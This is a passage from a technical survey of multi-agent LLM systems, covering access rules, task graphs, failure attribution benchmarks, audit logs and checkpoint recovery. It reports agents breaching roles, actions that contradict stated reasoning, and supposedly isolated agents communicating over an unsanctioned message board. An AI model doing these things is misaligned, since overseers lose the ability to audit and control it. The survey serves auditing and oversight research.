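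The program gives each document a visibility label and each agent a set of functions for listing documents with particular labels. The Composer and the Corroborator have the function for source documents, but the Critic doesn't, so a prompt telling it to consult the sources would have no effect. If the Corroborator finds an unsupported claim, the draft goes back to the Composer. Otherwise the Critic scores the draft from 0 to 100, and any draft scoring below 85 also goes back.

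Waites ran 474 projects in early 2026, of which 327 finished successfully at an average cost of $0.29. The Corroborator checked 733 documents and labelled 381 (52%) as fabricated, meaning they contained at least one unsupported claim. In 98 projects with complete review cycles, the Critic's score rose by an average of 24.9 points (95% confidence interval 20.3 to 29.6).

In one project, the Composer had to write a literature review from a raw search transcript that contained only titles, authors and snippets. It first invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. In its second draft, the Composer asked for clarification, and the Corroborator rejected that too. A plain bibliography passed the Corroborator but got 28 points from the Critic. The Composer then refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, which got 85 points. An expanded version of this refusal got 92.

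Waites presents the refusal as something no agent was instructed to do. However, according to the paper's appendix, the Composer's prompt forbids fabrication, and a prompt shared by all the agents instructs them to acknowledge uncertainty instead of fabricating. These instructions may explain much of the behaviour. Waites acknowledges that the Composer had also read material on institutional design.

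The numbers are hard to interpret too. Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign that the Corroborator discriminates between good and bad ones, but random verdicts would produce the same split. Nobody checked the verdicts independently. The Critic's scores come from a model, and the Composer keeps revising until the score reaches 85, so some of the improvement comes from the stopping rule. Most importantly, Waites did not compare the Critic with one that could open the sources but was instructed not to, an experiment he proposes as future work. His projects all used Claude 4.5 models under human supervision, and the system drafted the paper that describes it.

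Information can also get past limits on an agent's tools. In one part of the paper, the Critic has a function for listing feedback documents, which include the Corroborator's reports, and those reports could quote the sources. The appendix gives a narrower list without feedback documents. Whichever version is correct, a developer who wants to keep information from an agent has to trace that information through every document other agents derive from it.

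In 2003, Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel distinguished two ways to describe a multi-agent system. An agent-centred description starts from the individual agents and what goes on inside them, and the organization results from their interactions. An organization-centred description starts from groups, roles and rules of interaction, and assumes nothing about how an agent works internally. In their model, agents can communicate only within a group they share. Waites's access rules are organization-centred in this sense because they hold for any language model that plays the Critic.

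### Task graphs that agents change during a run

Sometimes nobody knows the subtasks well enough to draw the graph in advance. Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, let the agents build the graph as they work. Their framework, LATTE, has one Lead and several Workers that maintain a graph *G*ₜ = (*V*ₜ, *E*ₜ, *λ*ₜ) in each round *t*. The nodes in *V*ₜ are subtasks, not agents, and an edge (*u*, *v*) means that *v* can't begin until *u* is complete. The function *λ*ₜ gives each subtask's status and the agent that has taken it, if any. Pending subtasks whose predecessors are all complete form the "frontier" and can start immediately.

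The Lead writes a first version of the graph. In each round, the program looks for stalled Workers, computes the frontier, and calls agents only if there is work for them. The agents change the graph through seven operators. A Worker may add a subtask it discovers, claim one from the frontier, or mark its own as complete. Only the Lead may assign a subtask, take it back from a stalled Worker, force it to count as complete, or order a check of it. For example, a Worker cleaning a dataset might discover two further analyses, which the Lead then assigns to two other Workers. No operator can create a cycle, because the subtasks in it would wait for one another forever.

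LATTE's edges wouldn't be enough for the payment team, because an edge from "review the change" to "apply the change" opens when the review is done, even if the reviewer rejects the change. An idle Worker could then claim the "apply" subtask. The Lead could also force the review to count as complete. A developer would have to make the program withhold the "apply" subtask until the change is approved. LATTE forbids cycles, so a rejected plan would need new nodes for its second draft and second review, but both attempts would be visible in the graph.

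Mieczkowski and colleagues compared LATTE with four other designs on data analysis, debugging and extending a software library. They ran 300 trials with teams of five, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. LATTE's average accuracy was 80%, compared with 74% for agents without a leader, 70% for a leader with workers, 58% for a task graph that stayed fixed after planning, and 34% for MetaGPT. LATTE's advantage over the leaderless teams was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16), but those teams used nearly three times as many tokens as LATTE in successful trials. LATTE's graph separates the subtasks but has no operator for locking files, and its agents still overwrote one another's work 4.3 times per trial, compared with 35.4 times in leaderless teams.

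Anyone who inspects a LATTE run can see which subtasks existed in each round, who had them, and what they were waiting for. The Lead's interventions are also visible, so Mieczkowski and colleagues could count how often it took back stalled work (36% of trials) and ordered checks (19%). The graph doesn't contain the Lead's reasons for intervening. A status of "done" is weak evidence of good work, because the Worker who did the subtask usually sets it.

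### A trained coordinator

*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces the written routing rule with a small trained network. On each turn, the network picks one of seven language models and one of three roles. A Thinker plans, a Worker carries out a step, and a Verifier accepts the current answer or asks for a revision. The chosen model gets the whole transcript and a prompt for its role. The run ends when a Verifier accepts the answer or after five turns, so the user may receive an answer that no Verifier has accepted.

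The coordinator is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and an added "head" of about 10,000. It reads the transcript *s*, and the head takes the model's hidden state *h*(*s*), a list of numbers that represents what it has read. The head turns this into ten scores, seven for the models and three for the roles. In general form, the probability of a choice *a* is

*π*(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(*f*(*h*(*s*))ₐ),

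where *f* is the head, so a higher score makes a choice more likely. Training changes the head and a few thousand numbers inside the small model. An evolutionary algorithm tries about 32 slightly different versions of these parameters, runs each 16 times, and combines the versions that most often lead to a correct final answer.

Across four benchmarks, TRINITY made an average of about 22% fewer errors than the next-best method. The models in its pool date from 2025 or earlier, but the technique doesn't depend on them.

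A log of a TRINITY run can contain the model and role chosen on each turn, the scores behind the choice, every message, and each Verifier's judgment. It can't include a stated reason for a choice, because Xu and colleagues discard any text the coordinator generates. An operator can change a routing rule in LangGraph by editing a line of code, but to change how TRINITY's coordinator routes, they would have to retrain it or add code that overrides it. For the payment team, such code could prevent the coordinator from choosing the Executor until the Reviewer had approved.

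### Prompts, declarations and enforcement in real systems

A model can also choose the route through an otherwise explicit graph. In another of Google's examples, a model classifies a customer's message as a bug, a support request or a logistics question, and code sends the message to the matching handler. The program enforces the list of handlers, but the choice among them is emergent because it depends on how the model responds to its prompt. The TypeScript version searches the model's reply for the category names, so a reply of "not a BUG" would send the message to the bug handler.

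If the payment company adds a classifier like this and lets "minor" changes skip review, the path test will find a route to the Executor that avoids the Reviewer. Every edge still works as declared, but whether a risky change gets reviewed depends on how the classifier labels it. Waites's engine has a similar agent, the Commutator, which decides whether a project needs drafting or only verification.

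MetaGPT, introduced by Hong and colleagues in 2023, sets only part of its coordination in code. Its program fixes the order of work and the team, which consists of a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. These agents publish structured documents to a shared message pool, and each role takes the kinds it subscribes to. But prompts still guide the agents' judgments about whether a design meets the requirements.

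In the table, "prompts" means that a model's output settles the matter.

| System | Membership | Links | Order | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen's selector group chat | Enforced | No limits; everyone reads everything | Prompts | Prompts |
| OpenAI's handoffs | Enforced | Enforced; only registered handoffs | Prompts | Prompts |
| LangGraph with a coded router | Enforced | Enforced for who runs next, not for who reads what | Enforced | Code acts on a model's verdict |
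| LangGraph with Command | Enforced | Declared, if the developer annotates destinations | Left to each node | Code or prompts |
| Microsoft's typed workflow | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced | Code acts on a model's verdict |
| ADK graph with a classifier | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced up to the branch | Prompts pick the branch |
| ADK dynamic workflow | In code, not in the graph | In code, not in the graph | Enforced, but not declared in the graph | Code or prompts |
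| MetaGPT | Enforced | Partly enforced; each role subscribes to documents in a shared message pool | Enforced | Prompts |
| Waites's engine | Enforced | Enforced through each agent's tools | Enforced, apart from the Commutator's choices | Code applies a threshold to a model's score |
| LATTE | Enforced | Enforced between subtasks; no file locks | Enforced, on a graph that the agents edit | Code limits who may decide; prompts guide what |
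| TRINITY | Enforced | No limits; each chosen model reads the transcript | Trained network | A Verifier's acceptance or the turn limit ends the run |

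## Can an auditor tell which agent caused what?

Suppose the payment server goes down just after the Executor cuts its timeout from 30 seconds to 3. An auditor would want to know who made the change, what that agent had read, under whose authority it acted, and which earlier step caused the outage. The auditor can answer the first three questions from a good trace. Answering the fourth requires knowing how the run would have gone if one step had been different, which no record of the actual run contains.

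In the transcript version, the trace shows that the Executor made the tool call. A summary may have replaced part of the transcript before the call, so the auditor can tell what the Executor had read only if the harness saved the full context of each model call. Whether the Executor had authority to make the call is harder to establish. If the Reviewer wrote "fine once the timeout is fixed", the auditor has to interpret the same ambiguous sentence that the Executor did. In the linked version, the auditor can look up the verdict field.

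### Which steps could have influenced which

In 1978, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined a relation that captures "could have influenced" for programs that communicate by messages. He called it happened-before. For two events *a* and *b*, *a* → *b* holds in three cases:

- The same program does both, and *a* comes first.
- *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is its receipt.
- There is an event *c* such that *a* → *c* and *c* → *b*.

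If neither *a* → *b* nor *b* → *a* holds, the events are concurrent and neither could have influenced the other. Clock times can't replace this relation. If two Reviewers judge a plan in parallel and one finishes a minute earlier, its verdict still has no effect on the other's.

The first rule needs adjusting for language models, because an agent's earlier turn matters only if something from it is still in the agent's context.

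Suppose the team makes ten changes, and each change takes one turn each from the Planner, the Reviewer and the Executor. In the transcript version, these 30 turns form one conversation that every agent reads in full, so any of the 29 earlier turns could have influenced the last one. In the linked version, each change is a separate run with new contexts, so only the Planner's and Reviewer's turns in the same run could have influenced the last Executor turn. Across all 30 turns, the transcript version has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs in which the earlier turn could have influenced the later one, while the linked version has 30.

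This reduction depends on what the agents remember as well as how they are linked. If all three agents in the linked version kept their contexts from one change to the next, the last Executor turn could depend on nine earlier Executor turns, ten Reviewer turns and ten Planner turns, 29 in total again. If only the Executor started each change with a fresh context, the total would be 20.

Even a path with two suspects doesn't identify the cause. The Planner may have written "3 seconds" and the others passed it on. The Planner may have written "30 seconds" and the Reviewer miscopied it. Or the Executor may have received the right number and typed the wrong one. The links are the same in all three cases, so the auditor has to compare what each agent received with what it produced.

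The count of two is also wrong because the list of links in the linked version is incomplete. The Executor's job is to change the server's configuration, and the Planner has a tool for reading it. If each Planner reads the settings that the previous Executor left, each run could have influenced the next. By Lamport's third rule, the last turn then has 29 possible causes again. Omitting a link is worse than declaring one that nobody uses, because the auditor may rule out the agent that was responsible instead of just having extra agents to check.

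### The kinds of failure in MAST

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a catalogue of failures that auditors are likely to find in such traces. Six experts first read 150 traces from five frameworks, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2, without a prepared list of categories. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. Three annotators then labelled small batches independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the failure definitions until they agreed closely.

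They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A value of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.88. OpenAI's o1 model, given the definitions and some examples, agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, for a kappa of 0.77. These two figures imply a chance agreement of about 74%, because most failures are absent from most traces and "absent" is usually a safe answer. The model also missed 23% of the failures that the experts had marked. Cemri and colleagues used it to label most of the final collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

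The catalogue has 14 kinds of failure in three categories. Each category's percentage is its share of all the failures found, calculated by adding the figures for the individual kinds.

| Category | Share | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%); not recognizing that the task is complete (12.4%); disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Actions that don't match the agent's stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting away from the task (7.4%) |
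| Verification | 24% | Incorrect checks (9.1%); missing or incomplete checks (8.2%) |

The mismatches in the second row make it risky for an auditor to rely on an agent's stated reasoning to explain why it acted.

MAST's labels describe what went wrong but don't identify the agent responsible, and Cemri and colleagues warn that similar symptoms can have different causes. Suppose the Reviewer attaches a condition to a change, and the Executor applies the change without it. The Reviewer may have failed to pass the condition on, the Executor may have ignored it, or the harness may have dropped it from the context. MAST has a separate label for each of these. An auditor with a record of every message and every context could tell them apart by checking where the condition last appeared. In one of the paper's examples, a phone agent doesn't tell its supervisor which format a username needs, the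 supervisor doesn't ask, and the logins keep failing. Even a complete record wouldn't settle which of those two agents was more at fault.

Sometimes the cause of a failure is how the agents are organized, rather than any one agent. In ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a conversation without the chief executive's agreement. The program allowed this apparent breach of role. Changing the workflow to give the chief executive the final say contributed to a 9.4% rise in overall task success. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov likewise connect failures in their prediction-market experiment to how each team was organized. In one market, a chain of agents produced a confident forecast because the later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had supplied any real evidence. In another, agents that criticised one another's views talked a correct minority out of its position.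 The researchers suggest that a designer could predict such failures from a team's specification alone. Their evidence is a few single cases, but it gives an auditor reason to consider the coordination structure as a possible cause too.

MAST's percentages may not apply to every design. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems behind MAST share an orchestrator and a workspace. It argues that lost conversation history, conversation resets and repeated steps don't arise when each agent holds its own context. That seems too strong for repeated steps, since a single agent can repeat itself. But teams with separate contexts do have failures of their own, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs.

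### The decisive step

To assign blame, researchers need a definition of the step that made the difference. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed one that most later work has adopted. Let *τ* be a run, and let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, replace agent *i*'s mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and call the result *τ*⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if

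*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the cause.

If the Planner proposes a timeout of 3 seconds and the Reviewer approves it, both mistakes are decisive, because either a correct plan or a rejection would have kept the server up. Under the definition, the Planner is responsible because it acted first, but the company might reasonably blame the Reviewer, whose only job is to catch bad plans.

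The definition also leaves some doubt about what happens after the corrected step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness", while other authors let the run continue without adjusting them. Suppose the plan is bad and the Executor also picks the wrong server. On the first reading, correcting the plan means the Executor's choice is corrected too, so the Planner's mistake is decisive. On the second, neither mistake is decisive alone, because the Executor would still pick the wrong server if only the plan were corrected, and would still apply the bad plan if only its choice of server were corrected.

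The benchmark built on this definition, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs. An algorithm assembled a team for each task in 126 of them, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, Microsoft's hand-designed team of an orchestrator and agents for jobs such as browsing the web. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and step in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. The benchmark's answers are therefore expert judgments of what a correction would have changed, and nobody reran the systems to check them.

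Zhang, Yin and colleagues then asked language models to do the same job. The best method for naming the agent gave the model the whole trace at once and was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for naming the step had the model go through the trace one step at a time until it found a mistake, and was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. In the longest traces, accuracy at naming the step fell to nearly zero.

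Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because there are fewer agents. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. The step is usually more informative for a developer who has to fix a prompt or a tool.

### Progress in 2026

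Several methods published this year do much better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents one called EMFA. It starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces information back to the steps that supplied it. A model then goes through these steps in order and marks where an error first appears, where it spreads and where an agent corrects it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. The two searches produce at most four candidate causes, and the model judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

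*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines the points where one step uses information from another. It uses Jev, a model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers, to estimate which earlier steps each step depends on. BLADE keeps at most two likely sources per step, and Jev classifies how the step used each one. For example, the agent may have used the source faithfully, misread it, accepted it without checking, or passed on an error that was already there. Given the whole trace and these findings, Jev then picks the decisive step, which may be one without a finding.

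The table shows accuracy on Who&When for methods that didn't have the correct answer to the task. The figures for CHIEF, another method from 2026, are those Liao and colleagues list.

| Method | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole trace at once, GPT-4o (2025) | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
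| Step by step, GPT-4o (2025) | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Whole trace at once, Jev | 50.0% | 24.1% | 64.3% | 50.0% |
| BLADE, Jev | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |

The best methods now identify the right agent in roughly 70% of cases. They find the right step about half the time in the generated teams' runs, which have at most ten steps, and about a third of the time in Magentic-One's, which can have up to 130. The ranking among the top methods means little, since there are only 58 Magentic-One runs and EMFA beats CHIEF at finding the step by just two of them.

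It is also unclear how much of the progress comes from tracing dependencies. Jev finds the right step in half of the generated teams' runs just by reading the whole trace, while GPT-4o found it in only 13.5% the same way. But EMFA reaches 50% with GPT-4o, so careful analysis can make up for a weaker model. EMFA does worse with three newer models than with GPT-4o, perhaps because its instructions suit GPT-4o best.

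BLADE tests whether knowing the dependencies is enough. Guo and colleagues measured Jev's accuracy on the step under three conditions: with no extra evidence, with the estimated dependencies, and with the judgments of how each step used its sources.

| Runs | No extra evidence | Dependencies only | Dependencies and judgments of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, natural failures | 24.1% | 27.6% | 31.0% |
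| Generated teams, natural failures | 50.0% | 51.6% | 54.0% |
| Magentic-One, injected errors | 78.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| DyLAN, a debating team, injected errors | 52.6% | 53.9% | 56.6% |

The dependencies alone help a little in three cases and not at all in the fourth. The judgments of use add 2.4 to 3.4 points in all four cases. One failed run shows why. A program correctly computes that Braintree and Honolulu are the two birthplaces of US presidents farthest apart. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and that becomes the team's answer. The dependency is real and the source is correct, so only comparing the two steps reveals the mistake.

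An auditor can sometimes do as well or better with less evidence. BLADE examined only 13% to 23% of the connections, yet on three of the four sets of runs it did at least as well as a version that examined all of them. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a filter that removed irrelevant detail from traces but kept the context of each call. The filter improved all six attribution methods it was combined with, and the best combination named the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%. These results suggest that a shorter list of possible causes is useful even though it doesn't identify the actual cause.

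Over a larger set of 1,228 runs, BLADE averaged 66.8% accuracy in identifying the agent and 57.6% in identifying the step, but most of those runs contain errors that researchers had inserted. In Magentic-One's runs, BLADE found 80.9% of the inserted errors and only 31.0% of the natural ones. The natural errors may be harder to find because their traces are longer, but inserted errors may also stand out from the surrounding text. In 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, the log could give away the inserted error because the altered step was the only one that didn't match it, so Guo and colleagues had to delete the orchestrator's log before testing.

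An auditor investigating a single incident on a payment server can use a method that finds the right step a third of the time to decide where to look first, but not to reach a verdict. Such methods may be more useful across many incidents, since even the weak ones of 2025 correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures overall. This screening is also cheap. Guo and colleagues estimate that Jev's judgments on all 1,228 runs cost about $1.90.

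All of these methods have to guess the dependencies from text. Declared links and recorded contexts would show many of these dependencies directly, but none of the experiments above compares the same team with and without such records.

### PatchBoard's log of every change

PatchBoard is a system designed to keep this kind of record. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBoard*, replace conversation between agents with changes to a shared document. At the start, a model called the Architect writes a blueprint that specifies the document's fields, the agents, which fields each agent may read and write, and which changes wake which agent. After that, an agent can only propose an edit, in a format called JSON Patch that names the exact field. A program called the kernel accepts the edit only if it passes five checks:

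1. The edit has the right format.
2. The agent has permission to write to that field.
3. The edit works on a temporary copy of the document.
4. The resulting document still has the required fields and types.
5. The edit doesn't break any additional rules in the blueprint.

In the payment team, only the Reviewer would have permission to write to the verdict field. Its edit could also include a test that makes an approval fail if the Planner has changed the plan since the Reviewer read it.

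For each accepted edit, the kernel records the agent, the event that woke it, the edit itself, and hashes (short fingerprints of data) of what the agent saw and of the document after the edit. It also logs rejected edits, with the check they failed and the reason. An auditor can therefore rebuild every state of the document without calling a model again. The log shows which agent acted, what it had read and whether it had permission, but not which edit caused the outcome.

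The rejected edits are useful evidence too. In one run, the team had to put a clean apple on a dining table. The agent choosing the actions tried to put the apple down before walking to the table. A verifier rejected the action, and the next attempt succeeded. The log contains both the mistake and its repair, so an auditor investigating a failure in such a run could rule this mistake out as the cause.

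The apple task comes from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Zhang, Shi and colleagues tested each system on 126 games, five times each, using the same model, Qwen-plus, and a limit of 20 steps. PatchBoard completed 84.6% of the 630 episodes, compared with 61.6% for Flock, a framework in which agents share a blackboard, and 30.8% for a team built in LangGraph. PatchBoard used 45,500 tokens per success, compared with 64,200 for Flock and 368,300 for the LangGraph team. That team had a supervisor and three subagents, which is only one possible design, so its result is weak evidence about LangGraph in general. The experiment also doesn't compare explicit with emergent coordination, because LangGraph's graph is explicit too.

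Limiting how much agents read seems to have helped. Success fell sharply when the researchers removed the limits, and the smallest limit they tried, 1,000 characters, gave the best combination of success and cost. A small limit also helps an auditor, because an agent that reads less has fewer possible influences.

In another experiment, the researchers injected 200 faults of each type into PatchBoard and two simpler shared documents. The table shows how often faults of the first four types got into the shared record.

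| Fault | Plain shared document | Structured shared document | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed edit | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or type | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Edit without permission | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |
| Endless loop, share stopped | 12% | 39% | 96% |

The zeros mostly confirm that the kernel rejects the edits it was designed to reject. The false claims are more informative, because a false sentence can have the right format, be in the right field and come from an agent with permission to write it. On 240 questions that required evidence from several documents, PatchBoard's answers were about as accurate as those of the other two systems, and Flock made the fewest unsupported claims. Zhang, Shi and colleagues warn that a clean log may give users false confidence in its contents.

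The log's usefulness also depends on the blueprint. A model writes the blueprint, and the kernel checks its form but can't determine whether it gives each agent sensible permissions. If the Architect lets the Planner write to the verdict field, the kernel will accept the Planner's approval of its own plan. An auditor would see this in the log, but only after the change had taken effect. Zhang, Shi and colleagues call the system auditable, but they report no experiment in which a person or a model tries to find the cause of a failure with the log and without it.

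### Links that nobody declared

The main objection to auditing by declared links is that agents also affect one another by editing the same files, using the same tools and changing the same outside world, as the payment team does through its server's configuration. These connections can be unintended. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites research on hidden feedback loops between automated decisions, and on accidents that arise from interactions among controllers that each work as designed. In such cases, an auditor could check every agent separately and find nothing wrong.

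Agents can also communicate in ways their developers tried to prevent. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI had communicated through an unsanctioned message board during an incident in July. An auditor who assumed the agents were isolated would have treated each agent's actions as independent.

The best reply is that a declared structure at least defines what counts as a deviation. If it declares no links between agents, any message between two of them breaks a rule, and the auditor doesn't need to know what the message was for. In the transcript version of the payment team, no rule covers the Planner leaving a note for the Executor in a file, so it would be hard to say whether such a note was a breach or useful initiative.

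Programs can check for some deviations. *Maat* (2026) describes checks that compare each agent's behaviour with its declared role, look for missing fields in a handoff, and test whether names and other details stay the same from one agent to the next. In the payment team, the last check could catch a Reviewer that approves a change to one server and forwards a change to another. The paper acknowledges that public evidence for its role checks is still limited. None of these checks can detect a message on a path it doesn't monitor, so the definition of a deviation is only useful to an auditor who also monitors the files, the network and the tools.

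Developers can also declare more of the real links. The payment company could treat the server's configuration as a member of the team, with a link from the Executor for each change and links to the Planner and the Reviewer for each read. These links would be accurate, but on their own they wouldn't help much, because they would give the last Executor turn 29 possible causes. The company could shorten the list by having the tool return one setting at a time and logging every read. If the agents in the third and tenth runs read only the timeout, and the third was the only run before the tenth to change it, five other turns would remain as possible causes: the Planner's and the Reviewer's in the tenth run and all three in the third.

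## What must be saved for a paused run to continue correctly?

A run may stop because a machine crashes, because a cloud provider reclaims a cheap server at short notice, or because it has to wait overnight for a manager to approve a payment. To resume, the program needs a checkpoint, a saved state of the run. An interrupt is a planned halt to wait for outside input, such as the manager's answer.

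A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so saving an agent's context saves all the information its model was using. The team also has state outside its agents' contexts.

| Part of the state | Example in the payment team | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's context | The plan and the Reviewer's notes on it | The Reviewer starts again from nothing |
| Messages sent but not yet read | An approval on its way to the Executor | The Executor waits forever |
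| Pending decisions | A question that the manager hasn't answered | The run skips the question or asks it twice |
| Files and running programs | A half-edited configuration file, a test server | The contexts describe things that no longer exist |
| External effects | A refund that the bank has already paid | The Executor pays it again |

A checkpoint can restore everything in the table except external effects. If the bank has paid a refund, the checkpoint can only record that it did.

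Most checkpoints cover only some of these parts. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains that LangGraph and CrewAI, a framework for teams of role-playing agents, save the conversation, the workflow's progress and the pending steps, but not the agents' files or running programs. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, saves more. According to the institute's *Agent Checkpointing*, it saves the agent's state, chosen directories and the history of events, but not the memory of running programs, tool calls in progress or external effects.

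### Snapshots that could have happened

If the agents run as separate programs, copying their states one after another can produce a combination that never existed. Suppose the checkpointing program copies the Reviewer's state while the Reviewer is still reading the plan. The Reviewer then approves the plan, the Executor receives the approval, and the checkpointing program copies the Executor's state. In the saved version, the Executor has an approval that the Reviewer hasn't sent. After a restore, the Executor applies the change while the Reviewer judges the plan again. The Reviewer's model may reject the plan this time, even though the Executor has already applied the change.

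Copying in the other order can lose the message. If the program copies the Executor before the approval arrives and the Reviewer after it sends the approval, the restored Executor will wait for a message that the restored Reviewer has already sent and will not send again.

In 1985, K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a snapshot method that avoids both problems. It relies on Lamport's happened-before relation, written *a* → *b*, which an auditor can also use to determine which steps could have influenced which. Let *C* be the set of events that the snapshot includes. The snapshot is consistent if, whenever *b* is in *C* and *a* → *b*, *a* is also in *C*. It must also contain every message whose sending is in *C* but whose receipt is not.

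| Reviewer's saved state | Saved link | Executor's saved state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval not sent | Empty | Approval received | Impossible state |
| Approval sent | Empty | Approval not received | Lost message |
| Approval sent | Approval | Approval not received | Consistent; the program delivers the approval |
| Approval not sent | Empty | Approval not received | Consistent; the Reviewer judges the plan again |

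The method works without pausing the team, as long as each link delivers messages in order. The Planner saves its state and immediately sends a special message, called a marker, to the Reviewer. When the marker arrives, the Reviewer saves its state and sends a marker to the Executor, which saves its state when it receives that marker. If the Reviewer sends an approval after saving its state, the approval is behind the marker in the queue, so the Executor's saved state can't include it.

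An agent with several incoming links must also record the messages that were in transit. If the company adds a second Reviewer, the Executor saves its state when the first marker arrives, then records any message from the other Reviewer until that Reviewer's marker arrives.

Every link has to carry a marker, so the method needs a complete list of links. A declared graph can supply that list. But if the Planner leaves a note for the Executor in a shared file, no marker passes through the file, and the snapshot may show the Executor acting on a note that the Planner hasn't yet written.

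### What each design has to save

Many teams don't need markers, because a single program runs all the agents and can save between their turns. In LangGraph, the boundary between two rounds is a good place to save because no node is running, the nodes' results are in the shared state, and the graph determines which nodes come next. The declaration also lists what to save, including the plan, the verdict and the next node. According to *Safe to Resume?*, a run that resumes from such a boundary keeps everything before it and executes the later nodes again, including their model and tool calls.

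In the transcript version, only one agent speaks at a time and every message goes straight into the transcript, so saving the transcript at the end of any turn gives a consistent snapshot. But the transcript doesn't contain the division of work in a form that a program can restore. Suppose the Reviewer has written "fine once the timeout is fixed" and the Executor has replied that it will wait. After a restart, the model that reads the transcript to pick the next speaker may choose the Executor where it would earlier have chosen the Planner. The Executor's model then interprets the Reviewer's sentence again, and may treat it as an approval even if it treated it as a condition before the crash.

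The agents that built Carlini's C compiler claimed tasks by adding files to a shared directory. Those files survive a crash, but a claim file alone doesn't show whether the agent that wrote it is still working. An agent that restarts with an empty context might mistake its own old claim for another agent's and leave the task unfinished.

### A refund that the bank may already have paid

Suppose the payment team also handles refunds, and the Reviewer approves one for $500. The Executor sends the request and the bank pays, but the machine crashes before the program records the payment. After the restart, the checkpoint shows only that the refund was due. It would look the same if the machine had crashed just before sending the request.

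With at-least-once recovery, the program repeats any step that has no recorded result, so the customer may get $1,000. If the program skips the step instead, the customer may get nothing. Exactly-once recovery would pay the customer $500 whether or not the first payment went through, but the program can't achieve this alone because it can't determine which happened.

An idempotency key, a unique label for one request, solves this. Before contacting the bank, the program saves the key together with the amount and the recipient. After a crash, it sends the same request with the same key. If the bank has already paid a request with that key, it returns the earlier result and doesn't pay again. The table shows how many refunds the customer receives.

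| Moment of the crash | Retry without a key | No retry | Retry with the saved key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bank receives the request | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the bank pays, before the program records it | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The program has to create the idempotency key, because a model may write a different one when it retries. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers $500, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. When it retries, it generates a different identifier, so the payment service would treat the request as new. *ACRFence* also surveys 12 major frameworks and finds that none enforced exactly-once behaviour for tool calls.

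Some actions don't need a key. For example, setting the server's timeout to 30 seconds twice has the same result as setting it once, unless someone changed the setting in between.

### Six properties of a correct resume

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tests whether agent frameworks resume runs correctly. It first lists six properties that a developer would need to rely on.

| Property | In plain words | In the payment team |
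|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from its last recorded state, not from its starting values | The team keeps its third draft and doesn't return to the first |
| Effect exactly-once | No external action happens twice on the same branch of a run | The customer gets one refund |
| Fork determinism | If someone deliberately answers the same saved question in two ways, each answer has its own outcome | "Yes" pays the refund on one branch and "no" withholds it on the other |
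| Checkpoint validity | The program refuses to save data of the wrong form | A verdict can't be a blank |
| Consume-once | A question accepts one answer, and a repeated delivery of that answer has no effect | Clicking "approve" twice pays once |
| Recovery determinism | Identical saved records lead to identical decisions about which steps to skip or repeat | Two recoveries from the same record both skip the review |

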